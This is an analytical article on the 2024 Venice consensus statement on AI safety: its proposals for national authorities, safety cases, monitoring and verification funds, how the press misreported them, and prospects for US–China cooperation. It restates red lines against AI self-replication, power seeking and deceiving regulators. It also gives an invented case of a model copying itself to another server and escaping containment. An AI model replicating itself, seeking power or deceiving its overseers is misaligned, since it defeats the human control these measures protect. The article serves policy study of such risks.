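# How the press and policy analysts received the 2024 Venice statement on AI safety

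## What did the Venice statement ask for, and of whom?

The Venice statement is a set of recommendations on artificial intelligence (AI) that more than 30 scientists and policy figures from China, the West and elsewhere signed in September 2024. They had gathered in Venice for the third of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings of senior AI scientists that has since been held in Shanghai and London. AI safety here means work to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, whether by accident, through misuse or because people lose control of them. The statement, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), is mostly a list of non-binding recommendations for governments. It is full of "should", "could" and "should consider", words that journalists and policy researchers could easily lose when summarising it.

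### The meeting and the people who signed

The Safe AI Forum organised the meeting, with the Berggruen Institute, a think tank, as partner and host. The forum was then a project of FAR.AI, a non-profit research group in the United States, and later became independent, as FAR.AI announced in *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025). The meeting took place at the Casa dei Tre Oci, which belongs to the billionaire Nicolas Berggruen, as Meaghan Tobin reported in the *New York Times*. IDAIS dates the meeting to 5 to 8 September, while FAR.AI's announcement, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), gives 6 to 8 September. The statement came out on Monday 16 September.

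Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing convened the meeting. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, as has Geoffrey Hinton, who joined remotely. According to Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是“全球公共产品”,全球合作刻不容缓* (2024), three of the best-connected Chinese participants also joined remotely: the former diplomat Fu Ying, the policy scholar Xue Lan and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

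The scientists worked out the text, then presented it to a group of policy people who arrived on the second day. The group included Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who heads the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Sebastian Hallensleben, who chairs the European standards committee on AI. All three then signed the statement.

The IDAIS list marks 33 people as signatories of the Venice statement. About a dozen come from Chinese institutions. Two work for companies that build large AI models, Sam Bowman at Anthropic and Tang Jie at the Chinese firm Zhipu AI. Six belong to the organisers and the host, the Safe AI Forum, FAR.AI and the Berggruen Institute. Two are in or near Singapore's government: an executive of its digital regulator and the director of its AI safety institute. (AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced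 AI systems and research their risks.) Nobody is listed as a serving official of the United States or China, the two states whose agreement the proposals would need most.

### What the earlier meetings had already settled

Much of the Venice text builds on two predecessors. At the first dialogue, held near Oxford in October 2023, IDAIS (2023) had already called AI safety "a global public good" and asked for compulsory registration of powerful models, outside audits and "clear red lines". The second dialogue, in Beijing in March 2024, produced the lines themselves. A red line is something an AI system must never do or enable, and IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) has five:

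- **Autonomous replication or improvement.** No system should be able to copy or improve itself unless people explicitly approve and help.
- **Power seeking.** No system should act to increase its own power and influence unduly.
- **Assisting weapon development.** No system should make it substantially easier to design weapons of mass destruction, or breach the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
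- **Cyberattacks.** No system should be able to carry out, on its own, attacks that cause serious financial loss or comparable harm.
- **Deception.** No system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other four lines.

Three of the five red lines concern what a system is able to do, so a model can cross one while it is still in the laboratory and has hurt nobody. The signatories left the list open for additions, but in Venice they turned to who should check that models don't cross the red lines, and how.

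### A public good, and a date

Economists call something a public good when nobody can shut others out of it and one person's use leaves no less for others. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) gives the eradication of disease as one worldwide example. Once smallpox was gone, every country was free of it, including those that had paid nothing towards the campaign, and one country's protection did not reduce another's. Such goods run short because countries benefit whether or not they contribute, so each government can wait for the others to pay.

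The Venice signatories wrote that the global nature of the risks makes it "necessary to recognize AI safety as a global public good". This is an argument that protection from a catastrophe cannot stop at a border, and that states should provide it together even while they compete over the technology. The signatories therefore asked for safety to be a field of scientific cooperation "distinct from broader geostrategic competition" over what AI can do. Calling AI itself a global public good would be an argument about access, namely that poorer countries should share in the technology and what it can do for health or development.

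The statement does not define "global public good", which occurs in its title and once in the body. Blomquist and colleagues take it to mean that safety protocols and verification methods are themselves the good that everyone can use. That is a fair reading, but the statement does not spell it out. The researchers also raise a difficulty with this reading, which is that some safety techniques make models more capable too, giving a state a reason to keep those techniques to itself. Everyone may therefore benefit from safe AI without having access to the techniques used to achieve it.

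According to the signatories, experts agree that developers will probably build AI systems that match and surpass human intelligence within the next few decades, and many of those experts expect such systems "imminently". The statement presents only the claim about decades as agreed, and it doesn't specify how many experts expect imminent arrival or give a year. The wording also varies between official versions. The Chinese translation published by Tsinghua University omits "imminently" and says that many people think the systems will come sooner than the coming decades. FAR.AI's announcement says the systems "could potentially be developed imminently". The timing makes little difference to the proposals, since the signatories wanted states to prepare whatever the timescale.

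### What states should do first

The word "must" occurs six times in the English text. Four are general exhortations to prepare, to continue, to go further and to start research quickly. One of the other two introduces a more specific demand, that states give their AI safety institutes enough resources, keep holding international summits on AI and support other efforts at global governance. The signatories credited the two summits held by then, in Britain in November 2023 and in Seoul in May 2024, with leading to the institutes' creation.

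The remaining requests use the weaker verb "should". States should set up domestic authorities that can detect and respond to AI incidents and catastrophic risks on their own territory, and these authorities should then write a joint plan for severe incidents. They would have to do more than an institute that tests and researches, because they would register models and assess developers' evidence. The signatories did not say whether an existing institute could become such an authority. By far the most radical request, made in a single sentence, is that states should in the longer term also build an international regime "to prevent the development of models that could pose global catastrophic risks".

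The three detailed proposals come under a softer heading still. The international community, the signatories wrote, "should consider" setting them up.

### Emergency preparedness

The Venice statement first proposes that states agree on the technical and institutional measures they need before advanced systems arrive, with "an international body" to help them by bringing national authorities together. The body would ensure that every member adopts a minimum set of precautions: a register of models, disclosure rules, and tripwires. The English text doesn't define "tripwires", but the Chinese translation uses "early-warning trigger points", which suggests a pre-agreed sign of danger that sets off a response. Experts and national authorities should establish incident reporting and contingency plans.

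The proposed body would be modest at first. It would convene meetings and hold governments to a short list of requirements, but it would not license models or inspect laboratories. Over time it could also set standards for verification, and states could press each other to comply, for instance by limiting market access to those that meet global standards. The signatories called it an "initial coordination mechanism" and said states would eventually have to go further.

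### Safety assurance

Under the second proposal, companies developing the most advanced models "must" demonstrate to their national authority that what they build or release will not cross red lines such as the Beijing five. This is the strongest wording in the three detailed proposals, which do not use "must" anywhere else.

The signatories' method starts from early-warning thresholds, levels of capability at which a model may be close to crossing a red line. Some companies already had voluntary policies that tied stricter safeguards to more capable models, and the signatories wanted to build on these and make them consistent with each other. Below a threshold, limited testing is enough. Above it, the developer should submit a safety case. In engineering, a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to build or operate. The Venice definition also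 requires the analysis to be quantitative and strong enough to "convince the scientific community" that the design is safe. The signatories wanted more than tests because tests give only a coarse picture of a model and can reveal a danger but not rule one out.

The Venice statement says governments *should* require regular testing for dangerous capabilities and pre-release audits by outsiders with access to the developer's staff, systems and records. For models above a threshold, it says governments *could* also require independent experts to approve the safety case before the company trains the model further or releases it. This approval requirement is the nearest thing in the document to a licence, and the signatories offered it only as an option.

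Under the statement's proposals, checks would continue after release. Monitoring *could* include continuous automated assessment of the model's behaviour and a central database of incidents. Automatic checks *should* confirm that the assumptions in the safety case still hold, and safely shut the model down if someone runs the model in a setting the case does not cover. National systems may differ, but states *should* work towards recognising each other's.

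### Money for research and verification

The third proposal is that states, philanthropists, corporations and experts should enable independent research through a series of Global AI Safety and Verification Funds, which should grow to "a significant fraction" of world spending on AI research and development. The earlier Oxford and Beijing statements both called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety. That figure is not in the official Venice text, but it is in the version of the recommendations that Nathan Gardels included in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, published in the Berggruen Institute's magazine *Noema*. *Noema*'s version also defines a safety case differently, so it may come from an earlier draft.

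Part of the money would go to basic safety research and part to verification, or ways to check claims about an AI system without exposing the secrets behind it. These methods would first be used domestically, to check whether a developer really got the test results it reported and whether the promised safeguards are in place. Later they may let one state check another's claims, including its declarations of large training runs. The signatories mentioned independent audits, software that records what was done, and mechanisms built into AI chips. The rest of any deal between rivals probably depends on verification, because a government that cannot check whether the other side is keeping its word has little reason to keep its own. The signatories pointed out that trusted verification had made international agreements possible in tense times before.

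### One model, from the laboratory to the international body

In an invented example, a company is training a model, and in routine tests the model copies its own files to another server and starts itself up there, but only when the testers help with two of the steps. The model has not crossed the Beijing line on replication, because it needed human assistance, but it is clearly close enough to have passed an early-warning threshold.

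The company must now show its national authority that the model will not cross the line. It should present a safety case, in which it might argue that the model runs only on machines with no route to the open internet and estimate the chance of that isolation failing. Outside auditors should examine the evidence. If the government has chosen to require it, independent experts must approve the case before training resumes. Otherwise, the company must still demonstrate safety, but the statement contains no rule for what happens if the authority is unconvinced.

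Suppose the company releases the model to a few customers. Monitoring continues, and if a customer connects the model to the internet, the safety case no longer holds and an automatic check should shut the model down. If the model escapes anyway, the authority would report the incident to its counterparts abroad, and they would use their joint contingency plan.

The international body makes sure beforehand that this country and the others have a register, disclosure rules and tripwires, but it has no vote on the model's release. A government that approved the model without proper scrutiny could eventually lose access to foreign markets, but only if other states had agreed on that penalty and could find out.

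## How did the press report it, and how accurately?

The New York Times published the main original report on the Venice statement, *AI Pioneers Call for Protections Against ‘Catastrophic Risks’* (2024), on 16 September, the same day as the statement. A handful of websites covered it over the following days, but their writers mostly worked from the Times article, the statement or the organisers' press notices, and seem not to have interviewed anyone. No other large newspaper or news agency appears to have assigned a reporter to the story.

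### The New York Times article

Tobin, who covers business and technology in Asia from Taipei, treated the meeting itself as newsworthy, describing the dialogues as "a rare venue for engagement between Chinese and Western scientists" at a time of tense competition between the United States and China. Tobin noted that some of the Chinese institutes taking part advise their government, and that the group had briefed senior Chinese officials in Beijing earlier in the year. This angle was sensible because open letters about the dangers of AI were common by 2024, but few had a dozen signatories from Chinese institutions.

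Tobin interviewed Bengio and quoted two people from outside the dialogue, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment and Fu Hongyu of Alibaba's research institute. Tobin also quoted Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University who had signed the statement. If a catastrophe happened six months from now, or somebody found models starting to improve themselves, Hadfield asked, "who are you going to call?"

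The question is an argument for the first Venice proposal, an international body that brings national authorities together before an emergency. It can also persuade readers who think such an emergency is unlikely. Hadfield made that point on X the same day, writing that people do not have to agree on how probable a catastrophe is to agree that there should be protocols for one. The technology site DevX later reproduced the post, but the Times article does not include this argument.

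Tobin's article describes the proposals in two short paragraphs, covering most of the first proposal and very little of the other two. Countries would set up safety authorities to register the AI systems within their borders, the authorities would agree on red lines and warning signs, and an international body would coordinate it all. Governments would also need a way to discuss risks without making companies share proprietary information with competitors, which is the closest the article comes to the Venice proposals on verification. It doesn't mention safety cases, outside audits, monitoring after release or the research funds.

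Two details in the article are slightly inaccurate. In the line under the headline, the scientists call for "an international authority to oversee artificial intelligence", which sounds like a regulator. But as Tobin explains in the text, the body they wanted first would mainly have coordinated national authorities. They left anything stronger for the long run. The article also describes the new authorities agreeing on red lines, but the signatories already had five from Beijing and had come to Venice to discuss how to enforce them.

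### How the story spread

*AI Pioneers Call for Protections Against 'Catastrophic Risks'*, posted the same day on Slashdot, a discussion site popular with programmers, summarises Tobin's article. Most of the comments under it are sceptical, though some readers had not got past the newspaper's paywall. One commenter predicted that nobody would keep to an agreement once profit or national security was at stake, and another reduced the scientists' message to a request for money.

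Two readers objected to the red line on self-copying. One called it "a very low bar", and the other pointed out that perfect copying is among the basic things computers do. They were right about the version they read, but it left out an essential condition. The Beijing line forbids a system from copying itself *without explicit human approval and assistance*. Tobin had shortened this to a system that "could copy itself" before Slashdot's editors saw it.

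*Fortune* followed on 17 September with Quiroz-Gutierrez's *AI could soon be beyond our control* (2024). Quiroz-Gutierrez worked mainly from the statement and covered points Tobin had left out, including the research funds and the idea that engineers should have a personal duty to the public, as doctors and lawyers do. Some of the background probably came from the Times, since both articles mention Hinton's decade at Google and Yao's influence on the founders of Chinese technology companies.

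Breitbart covered the statement on 18 September with "killer computers" in its headline, a phrase the statement does not contain. The signatories wrote about people losing control of AI or misusing it.

The technology site Futurism also quoted the statement itself at length. Unusually, its writer offered an opinion, saying that the recommendations were probably good but that the signatories were "relatively vague" about what the risks are and how they might come about. The criticism is partly fair, because the signatories never described how a catastrophe would unfold. They did name loss of control and malicious use, and referred readers to the Beijing red lines, which are more specific. The writer also noticed that they had not said whether their international bodies should sit inside the United Nations, a real gap that the other reports do not mention.

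Cointelegraph, a cryptocurrency news site, combined the statement with quotations from the Times. DevX then merged Cointelegraph's account with *Fortune*'s without reconciling them, so its article says first that three Turing Award winners joined "a dozen top scientists" and later that there were more than 30 signatories. The article also presents posts from X as if they were all reactions to the statement, but only two, by Hadfield and by the Berggruen Institute, concern Venice. One of the others, by the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, dates from 15 September, the day before the statement came out, and another is about a different report.

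Other outlets used the organisers' words. IT-Online, in South Africa, reprinted FAR.AI's *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* almost unchanged. Pathak, in *Top AI Scientists Urge Global Collaboration to Tackle AI Risks*, rewrote a different notice for Crypto India Magazine and repeated its claim that the meeting focused on artificial general intelligence, a term the statement does not use. These articles are not independent accounts of the meeting, although the outlets had no stake in it.

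A better short summary appeared that autumn in AI Safety in China, an English-language newsletter from the Beijing-based organisation Concordia AI. Concordia's founder, Brian Tse, did not sign the Venice statement but signed the Shanghai statement the following year, according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*.

All of these writers mentioned national authorities or some form of international coordination. They were much less consistent about the other two proposals:

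| Report | Written from | Safety cases | Research funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tobin | Interviews and the statement | No | No |
| Slashdot | Tobin's article | No | No |
| Quiroz-Gutierrez | The statement, probably with Tobin's article | No, "pledges" instead | Yes |
| Futurism | The statement | No | No |
| DevX | *Fortune* and Cointelegraph | Framework named but not explained | Yes |
| IT-Online | FAR.AI's notice | Yes | Yes |
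| Pathak | Another notice from the organisers | Framework named but barely explained | Yes |
| AI Safety in China | The statement | Yes | Yes |

Readers of a reprinted press notice in South Africa learned more about what AI developers would have to do than readers of the New York Times did. Safety cases are hard to explain in a news story, but they belong to the part of the statement with the firmest demand on companies. Without them, the statement looks like little more than a call for diplomacy.

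### Where the reports depart from the statement

Tobin wrote that the scientists had warned that AI could overtake its makers "within a matter of years". That phrase does not appear in the statement. The signatories presented the coming decades as the agreed period and added that many experts expect such systems "imminently". "A matter of years" is a reasonable paraphrase of "imminently", but Tobin presented the view of many experts as a warning from the whole group and left out the decades.

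Later in September, D'Souza (2024) repeated Tobin's version word for word in *Even as ChatGPT becomes ubiquitous, A.I. pioneers warn of existential risks*, on the education site EdSource. Futurism's writer avoided the problem by quoting the original sentence in full.

Quiroz-Gutierrez's description of the second proposal is probably the most misleading passage in any of the reports. Under the heading "Developer AI safety pledges", the article describes companies promising not to cross red lines or build certain kinds of system. The signatories wanted companies to *demonstrate* to a national authority that their systems would not cross the lines, with outside auditors checking the evidence. The proposal was meant to go beyond the companies' existing voluntary promises, but a reader of *Fortune* would think the scientists had asked for more such promises.

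Quiroz-Gutierrez also merged two institutions, writing that in the long term a new international body should prevent the development of dangerous models, then quoting a sentence from the statement about what "this body" would do. That sentence is about the modest coordinating body the signatories proposed for the near term. They left a regime for preventing dangerous models to the long run. Merging the two makes the near-term proposal look far more drastic than it was, and a government might well accept the coordinating body but refuse the regime.

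Quiroz-Gutierrez also wrote that governments ought to see AI more as a public good than as an exciting new technology. The signatories said this of AI *safety*, so the article turns a request for joint protection into something closer to a request to share the technology. DevX copied the mistake, then gave the correct version a few paragraphs later in the half taken from Cointelegraph. The mistake is easy to make, and Gardels made it too, writing of "regulating AI as a global public good" in the text of the *Noema* article after getting it right in the headline.

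*Fortune*'s other errors are smaller. Quiroz-Gutierrez dated the Beijing meeting to the previous year, though it took place in March 2024, and said that the scientists had praised the talks between the United States and China in Geneva that May. The IDAIS text credits the intergovernmental summits in Britain and Seoul but does not mention Geneva. Tobin had mentioned the Geneva talks as background, and Quiroz-Gutierrez may have taken them from there and mistakenly attributed them to the signatories. The article also quotes a list of red lines as the Beijing statement's, but the list comes from IDAIS's summary of that statement. Futurism's writer placed Hinton at a "Turing Institute", apparently through confusion with the Turing Award.

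The reporters correctly conveyed the general message that a group including prominent Chinese and Western researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe and wanted governments to prepare together. None of these mistakes makes the scientists look foolish. They matter most to readers who want to know what governments or companies would have had to do.

### *Noema*'s version of the text

*Noema* is a different case, because it belongs to the institute that hosted the meeting. Gardels, its editor-in-chief, co-founded the Berggruen Institute and advises it. The article introduces the three recommendations as "reported here in full", so a reader would naturally take them for the official text. Much of the wording is identical, but several passages differ:

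| Subject | Official text | *Noema* |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the research funds | "a significant fraction" of global spending on AI research and development | "a third of AI research and development" |
| What a safety case is | "a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community" that the design is safe | A demonstration that the design has "a low probability of harm", made "in a transparent, explainable manner" |
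| International work on safety rules | "development and auditing" | "development and eventual auditing" |

The first difference is the biggest. Companies could have met the earlier statements' target of a third with work in their own laboratories. *Noema*'s version is more demanding because the money would go through independent funds. Anyone who quotes the figure from *Noema* attributes to the Venice signatories a number they did not put their names to.

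The two definitions of a safety case would also lead to different arguments between a developer and a regulator. The official definition requires the developer to produce numbers and convince scientists in general. *Noema*'s has the advantage of specifying what the developer must show, that harm is improbable, but it does not require a quantitative analysis or specify who has to be convinced.

Gardels may have printed an earlier draft. The figure of a third seems to be left over from the two previous statements, and a magazine editor is unlikely to have invented it. The official Chinese translation, which Tsinghua University published, provides some weak evidence too. Where the official English says that more rigorous checks "are needed" for the most capable models, both *Noema* and the Chinese translation say "we must" adopt or move to them, so the translators may have started from an English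 text closer to *Noema*'s. But a translator could easily have arrived at "must" independently, and the Chinese agrees with the official English on the funds and the definition of a safety case. *Noema* does not explain the differences, so this explanation remains a guess.

Gardels also made some mistakes about the history. He placed the first dialogue at Bletchley Park, where the British government held its AI summit in November 2023. *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), a notice from CHAI, Stuart Russell's research centre at Berkeley, records that the scientists met at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. Gardels also called Venice the "first-ever consensus" of its kind, though the Oxford statement had already described AI safety as a global public good, and his own article calls the Venice agreement the most substantive "so far". Describing the group as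 "disinterested scientists" is generous too, since two of the signatories worked for companies building large models.

### Coverage in Chinese

There seems to have been almost no Chinese-language coverage beyond one long article, which Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR) put on its website on 18 September. Ya-Qin Zhang, who heads AIR, was one of the four conveners of the Venice meeting. According to Tsinghua University's page, the article came from the organisers' account on the social network WeChat, so it is republished publicity. It is still more complete than anything in the English-language press, because it reproduces the whole statement in both Chinese and English. Tsinghua AIR's *Western and Chinese scientists* (2024), the institute's English notice of the same day, is much shorter and repeats the organisers' press text.

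Chinese newspapers appear to have ignored the meeting. AI Safety in China, which closely follows Chinese discussion of AI risks, gives some indirect support for this. Its issue summarising the Venice statement mentions an article by the state news agency Xinhua on the dangers of AI agents, but no Chinese press report on Venice.

The Chinese press did cover the next dialogue, in Shanghai in July 2025. Gu Yu (古雨, 2025), in *“AI教父”辛顿, 姚期智等科学家*, reported on it for Huanqiu, the Chinese website of the state-run *Global Times*. Gu compared the Shanghai statement with the Beijing one of March 2024 but did not mention the more recent meeting in Venice. One article is weak evidence, but the location may explain much of the difference in coverage. Two Shanghai research institutes co-hosted the 2025 meeting and had good reason to publicise it in China, while American organisations had run the one in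 Venice.

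## Did analysts think the United States and China could cooperate as it asked?

Most people who wrote about the Venice statement did not ask whether the United States and China could carry it out, but Tobin did. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, told Tobin that each government worries that if it were to "pump the brakes" for safety, the other would "zoom ahead". He did not expect this suspicion to fade.

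### The fear of being overtaken

Sheehan's doubt applies even if both governments accept everything the scientists wrote about catastrophe. They might prefer slowing down together to racing, but neither wants to slow down alone, and neither can see enough of the other's laboratories to be sure that both are slowing down.

This is awkward for the signatories, who wanted states to cooperate on safety while competing over capabilities. Some of their proposals, such as reporting incidents to a foreign counterpart or agreeing on a contingency plan, would have almost no effect on a country's position in that competition. But if a company has to stop training until independent experts approve its safety case, its competitors abroad gain however many weeks that takes. The proposals that would restrain developers most are also the hardest to separate from the competition.

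The signatories proposed verification, which would let one state check that another was also following the rules. That is the right kind of answer to Sheehan's problem, but in 2024 verification was largely a research programme for which the signatories were still seeking funding.

*China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024), published about three weeks before the statement, gave a fuller and somewhat more hopeful account. Sheehan called binding agreements on the most advanced AI "a long shot" but saw room for narrow technical exchanges on testing for dangers that cross borders. In July 2024, the Chinese Communist Party's leaders had called for oversight systems to ensure AI safety, in a passage that also covers disasters, food, drugs and biosecurity. Sheehan inferred that they were thinking of large public emergencies rather than politically sensitive chatbot answers.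 The leaders were just as worried about falling further behind the United States.

Sheehan also observed that senior scientists have more say over policy in China than in the United States, because academics fill the Chinese government's advisory bodies. If that is right, Andrew Yao's signature probably counted for more in Beijing than Stuart Russell's did in Washington.

### Soviet and American scientists as a precedent

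Bengio answered the doubt by reminding Tobin that American and Soviet scientists had kept talking at the height of the Cold War, and that their talks helped their countries coordinate to avert a nuclear catastrophe.

Gardels made the same comparison at greater length in *Noema*. In 1955 Albert Einstein and the philosopher Bertrand Russell called on scientists from East and West to discuss the danger of nuclear weapons together, and about thirty of them met in 1957 in Pugwash, Nova Scotia. Gardels says the Pugwash conferences influenced the agreements against chemical and biological weapons and three treaties that restricted nuclear tests, the spread of nuclear weapons and missile defences. The conferences won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

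*International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), a guide for people who organise meetings like the one in Venice, is more cautious. It mentions only the test ban and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and says the conferences are credited with *contributing* to them. The second treaty dates from 1972, fifteen years after the first conference, and the Venice signatories thought they might have much less time than that.

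Pugwash also faced more difficulties than Gardels's summary suggests. According to Guest and colleagues, it lost credibility in the United States because much of its money came from Cyrus Eaton, whom many Americans thought biased towards communism. President Johnson's administration avoided close association with it for fear of political attacks. Others thought the conferences too anti-communist. Soviet participants had closer ties to their government than the Americans had to theirs, and Guest and colleagues expected the same imbalance with Chinese participants today. Chinese scientists had little involvement in Pugwash.

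The technology is different too, in at least three ways that matter for the analogy.

Private companies build most of the leading AI models, whereas governments owned the nuclear weapons they were negotiating about. Gardels conceded part of this, writing that billions from Big Tech had put AI development in the hands of "the most ambitious and least cautious". An agreement between Washington and Beijing would therefore not be enough, since each government would also have to make its own companies comply. Two years later, the American government floated a much lighter arrangement, which was to ask American and Chinese laboratories to "police themselves" and share information, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US, China to discuss AI safety risks, cooperation on cyberattacks* (2026).

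Limits on AI are also harder to verify than limits on nuclear tests. Instruments in other countries can detect a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere, but the test ban still left out underground explosions, partly because the two sides could not agree on inspections. A dangerous training run takes place in a data centre that looks much like any other and produces files that someone can copy.

Finally, AI models, unlike warheads, can be sold to hospitals and banks. A country that holds back a model may therefore give up a great deal of income along with the military advantage.

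The Cold War analogy works better for a smaller kind of cooperation. Sheehan recalled that the United States once shared technology for preventing accidental nuclear detonations with the Soviet Union, because it was safer if the enemy's weapons did not go off by mistake. He added that no equivalent existed for AI. Daniel Castro, an American technology policy analyst, later made a similarly limited comparison with the Cold War in an article for *China Daily*. According to a summary by the think tank ITIF (2025), he proposed joint research, incident reporting and shared attempts to find faults in models, none of which would require the two countries to have the same laws. This supports the Venice statement's proposals on research and incidents, but offers little support for the long-term regime it proposed to prevent dangerous models.

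### What a meeting of scientists can and cannot do

Guest and two colleagues wrote their guide for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, and published it in October 2023, the month of the first IDAIS meeting. One of them, Fynn Heide, later led the Safe AI Forum, which organised the Venice meeting. The guide is therefore better evidence of what an organiser hoped for than of what the dialogues achieved.

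They expected meetings of this kind to help participants understand the risks better and take that understanding back to their institutions. They also thought the meetings might lead to official cooperation, such as a treaty.

They also had a partial reply to Sheehan's doubt. Each side may skip precautions because it assumes the other will not take any, and a joint public statement can weaken that assumption by showing that experts in both countries are worried. The Venice statement showed that the scientists were worried, but it could not show that either government would wait for the other, which is what Sheehan doubted.

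The guide describes three risks. People who hear that AI could become powerful enough to cause a catastrophe may decide that their own country should get it first. Participants may lose influence at home if others accuse them of consorting with an adversary or of conducting foreign policy without permission. Researchers who discuss safety in detail may give away techniques for building stronger models. Guest and colleagues thought this last risk was small because researchers who want to share such techniques can already publish them.

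Some of their advice fits Venice well, such as inviting people from other countries so that the meeting looks less like a contest between the United States and China. They also recommended meeting on neutral ground, such as Singapore or Switzerland. Venice was a less obvious choice, since Italy is an American ally and the host was an American institute.

### A technology nobody understands yet

Fu Hongyu, who directs AI governance at Alibaba's research institute, AliResearch, told Tobin that AI changes so fast that a single company or government struggles to decide what to do about it, and that "nobody knows what the future of A.I. looks like". This gives rivals a reason to cooperate even if they don't trust each other, since they could at least share what they know.

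For the same reason, firm rules are harder to write. A threshold that seems sensible one year may be useless the next, and a government will hesitate to bind itself to rules whose cost it cannot estimate. The signatories had allowed for some of this by asking experts and authorities to keep their list of verified practices up to date. The difficulty Fu Hongyu described is real, though he works for a company that builds large models, and such companies often prefer flexible rules.

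### Thorbecke's column and the objection from present harms

Catherine Thorbecke, who writes about Asian technology for Bloomberg, discussed the Venice meeting in *Where the US and China Can Find Common Ground on AI* (20 September 2024), which the investment website Advisor Perspectives reprinted. She agreed with Sheehan that the two countries were unlikely to work together on the risks "anytime soon", citing their mutual suspicion. But she urged policymakers in both countries to learn from the scientists, who had found at least some common ground.

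Thorbecke mainly criticized how Americans used the race with China as an argument. Opponents of a California AI safety bill had just argued that it would help China take the lead. She thought this a poor excuse for avoiding oversight, since China was advancing quickly under much stricter rules. Her point is a useful correction to the idea that any regulation means losing the race. But most of the Chinese rules she described dealt with matters such as deepfakes, copyright and the release of chatbots, so they are weak evidence that a country could halt a large training run and keep its place.

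Thorbecke reported a second doubt, that warnings of catastrophe distract from harms AI already causes, including deepfakes, misinformation, copyright infringement and lost jobs. She replied that American lawmakers had done little about those harms either. She wanted narrow laws against the known harms now, while governments and companies worked out guardrails for the more distant dangers. She conceded that the scientists might be wrong about catastrophe, but thought the risk was too great to dismiss.

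Her first reply is only partly convincing. If Congress has acted on neither kind of harm, the warnings probably aren't what is holding it back, though they may still take up attention that campaigners could have used. China is a better example for her side, because its government regulated deepfakes before its leaders began calling for AI safety oversight. Some of the Venice proposals, such as outside auditors and an incident database, could also help with ordinary harms by picking up everyday failures as well as warning signs of something worse. But the five red lines don't cover job losses.

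Thorbecke attributed this objection to "a chorus of voices" without naming any of them. Sheehan also mentioned it without names, before the Venice meeting, and the news reports on the statement do not quote a named critic who made it. Many people had raised the objection against warnings about AI in general, but they were not necessarily critics of the Venice proposals, which some of them may never have read.

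### What the two governments did next

The first agreement after the Venice meeting came later in 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over nuclear weapons. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026), from the newsletter AI Safety in China, traces this agreement to official talks in May 2024, four months before the Venice meeting. The two governments then held no formal talks on AI risks for two years.

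Kevin Werbach, who teaches at the Wharton School, wrote *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* (2025) during that gap. He described an American administration that saw AI as a race it could and should win, but he thought both countries still had an interest in preventing AI systems from acting in ways their makers never intended. He thought cooperating against deliberate misuse would be harder, because hacking tools and AI-driven persuasion are useful to armies and spies, and neither country was likely to give them up.

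By Werbach's distinction, some of the red lines that the Venice signatories relied on would be easier to agree on than others. Governments have little to gain from a model that deceives its designers or copies itself without permission, so agreement on those lines is at least conceivable, but accepting the line on cyberattacks would mean giving up something they want.

Relations between the United States and China began to improve when President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026 and the two countries agreed to set up an official AI dialogue. Chinese experts wanted to keep the dialogue modest. AI Safety in China reported that Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University called a sweeping framework unrealistic and suggested narrower subjects, including a way to communicate about AI incidents.

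By then Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, had proposed "AI safety in parallel", a form of cooperation that might work even if the two countries remained suspicious of each other. Each would make its own systems safer for the sake of its own security, whatever the other did, and the two would exchange testing methods and explain their precautions. Binding agreements would be welcome but not necessary. He suggested that Americans should want even an adversary to adopt a technique that made a model 25 per cent safer and only 2 per cent more capable.

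The plan avoids the problem Sheehan had described to Tobin, because nobody has to slow down based only on a promise. But it leaves out much of what the Venice signatories wanted, including common thresholds and an international body to press for compliance.

Sheehan and Thorbecke both insisted that safety should not become a bargaining chip in disputes over trade or computer chips, which is close to what the signatories asked for. The signatories had made that separation harder by suggesting that states could tie market access to compliance with safety standards. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, described why the separation matters in Beijing, where officials fear that safety is a pretext for holding China back. A social media account affiliated with the Chinese state broadcaster had warned that safety talks might become another attempt to contain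 China's technology. Americans fear that China will overtake them while they are being careful.

During Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed on a dialogue about AI's risks and benefits and a channel for AI-related incidents, as Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported. The visit brought no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating. The channel resembles the incident reporting that the signatories had proposed, but it connects only two countries, and the signatories had wanted a wider network of national authorities.

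Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen that November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side had explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). The Venice proposals did not cover military command.

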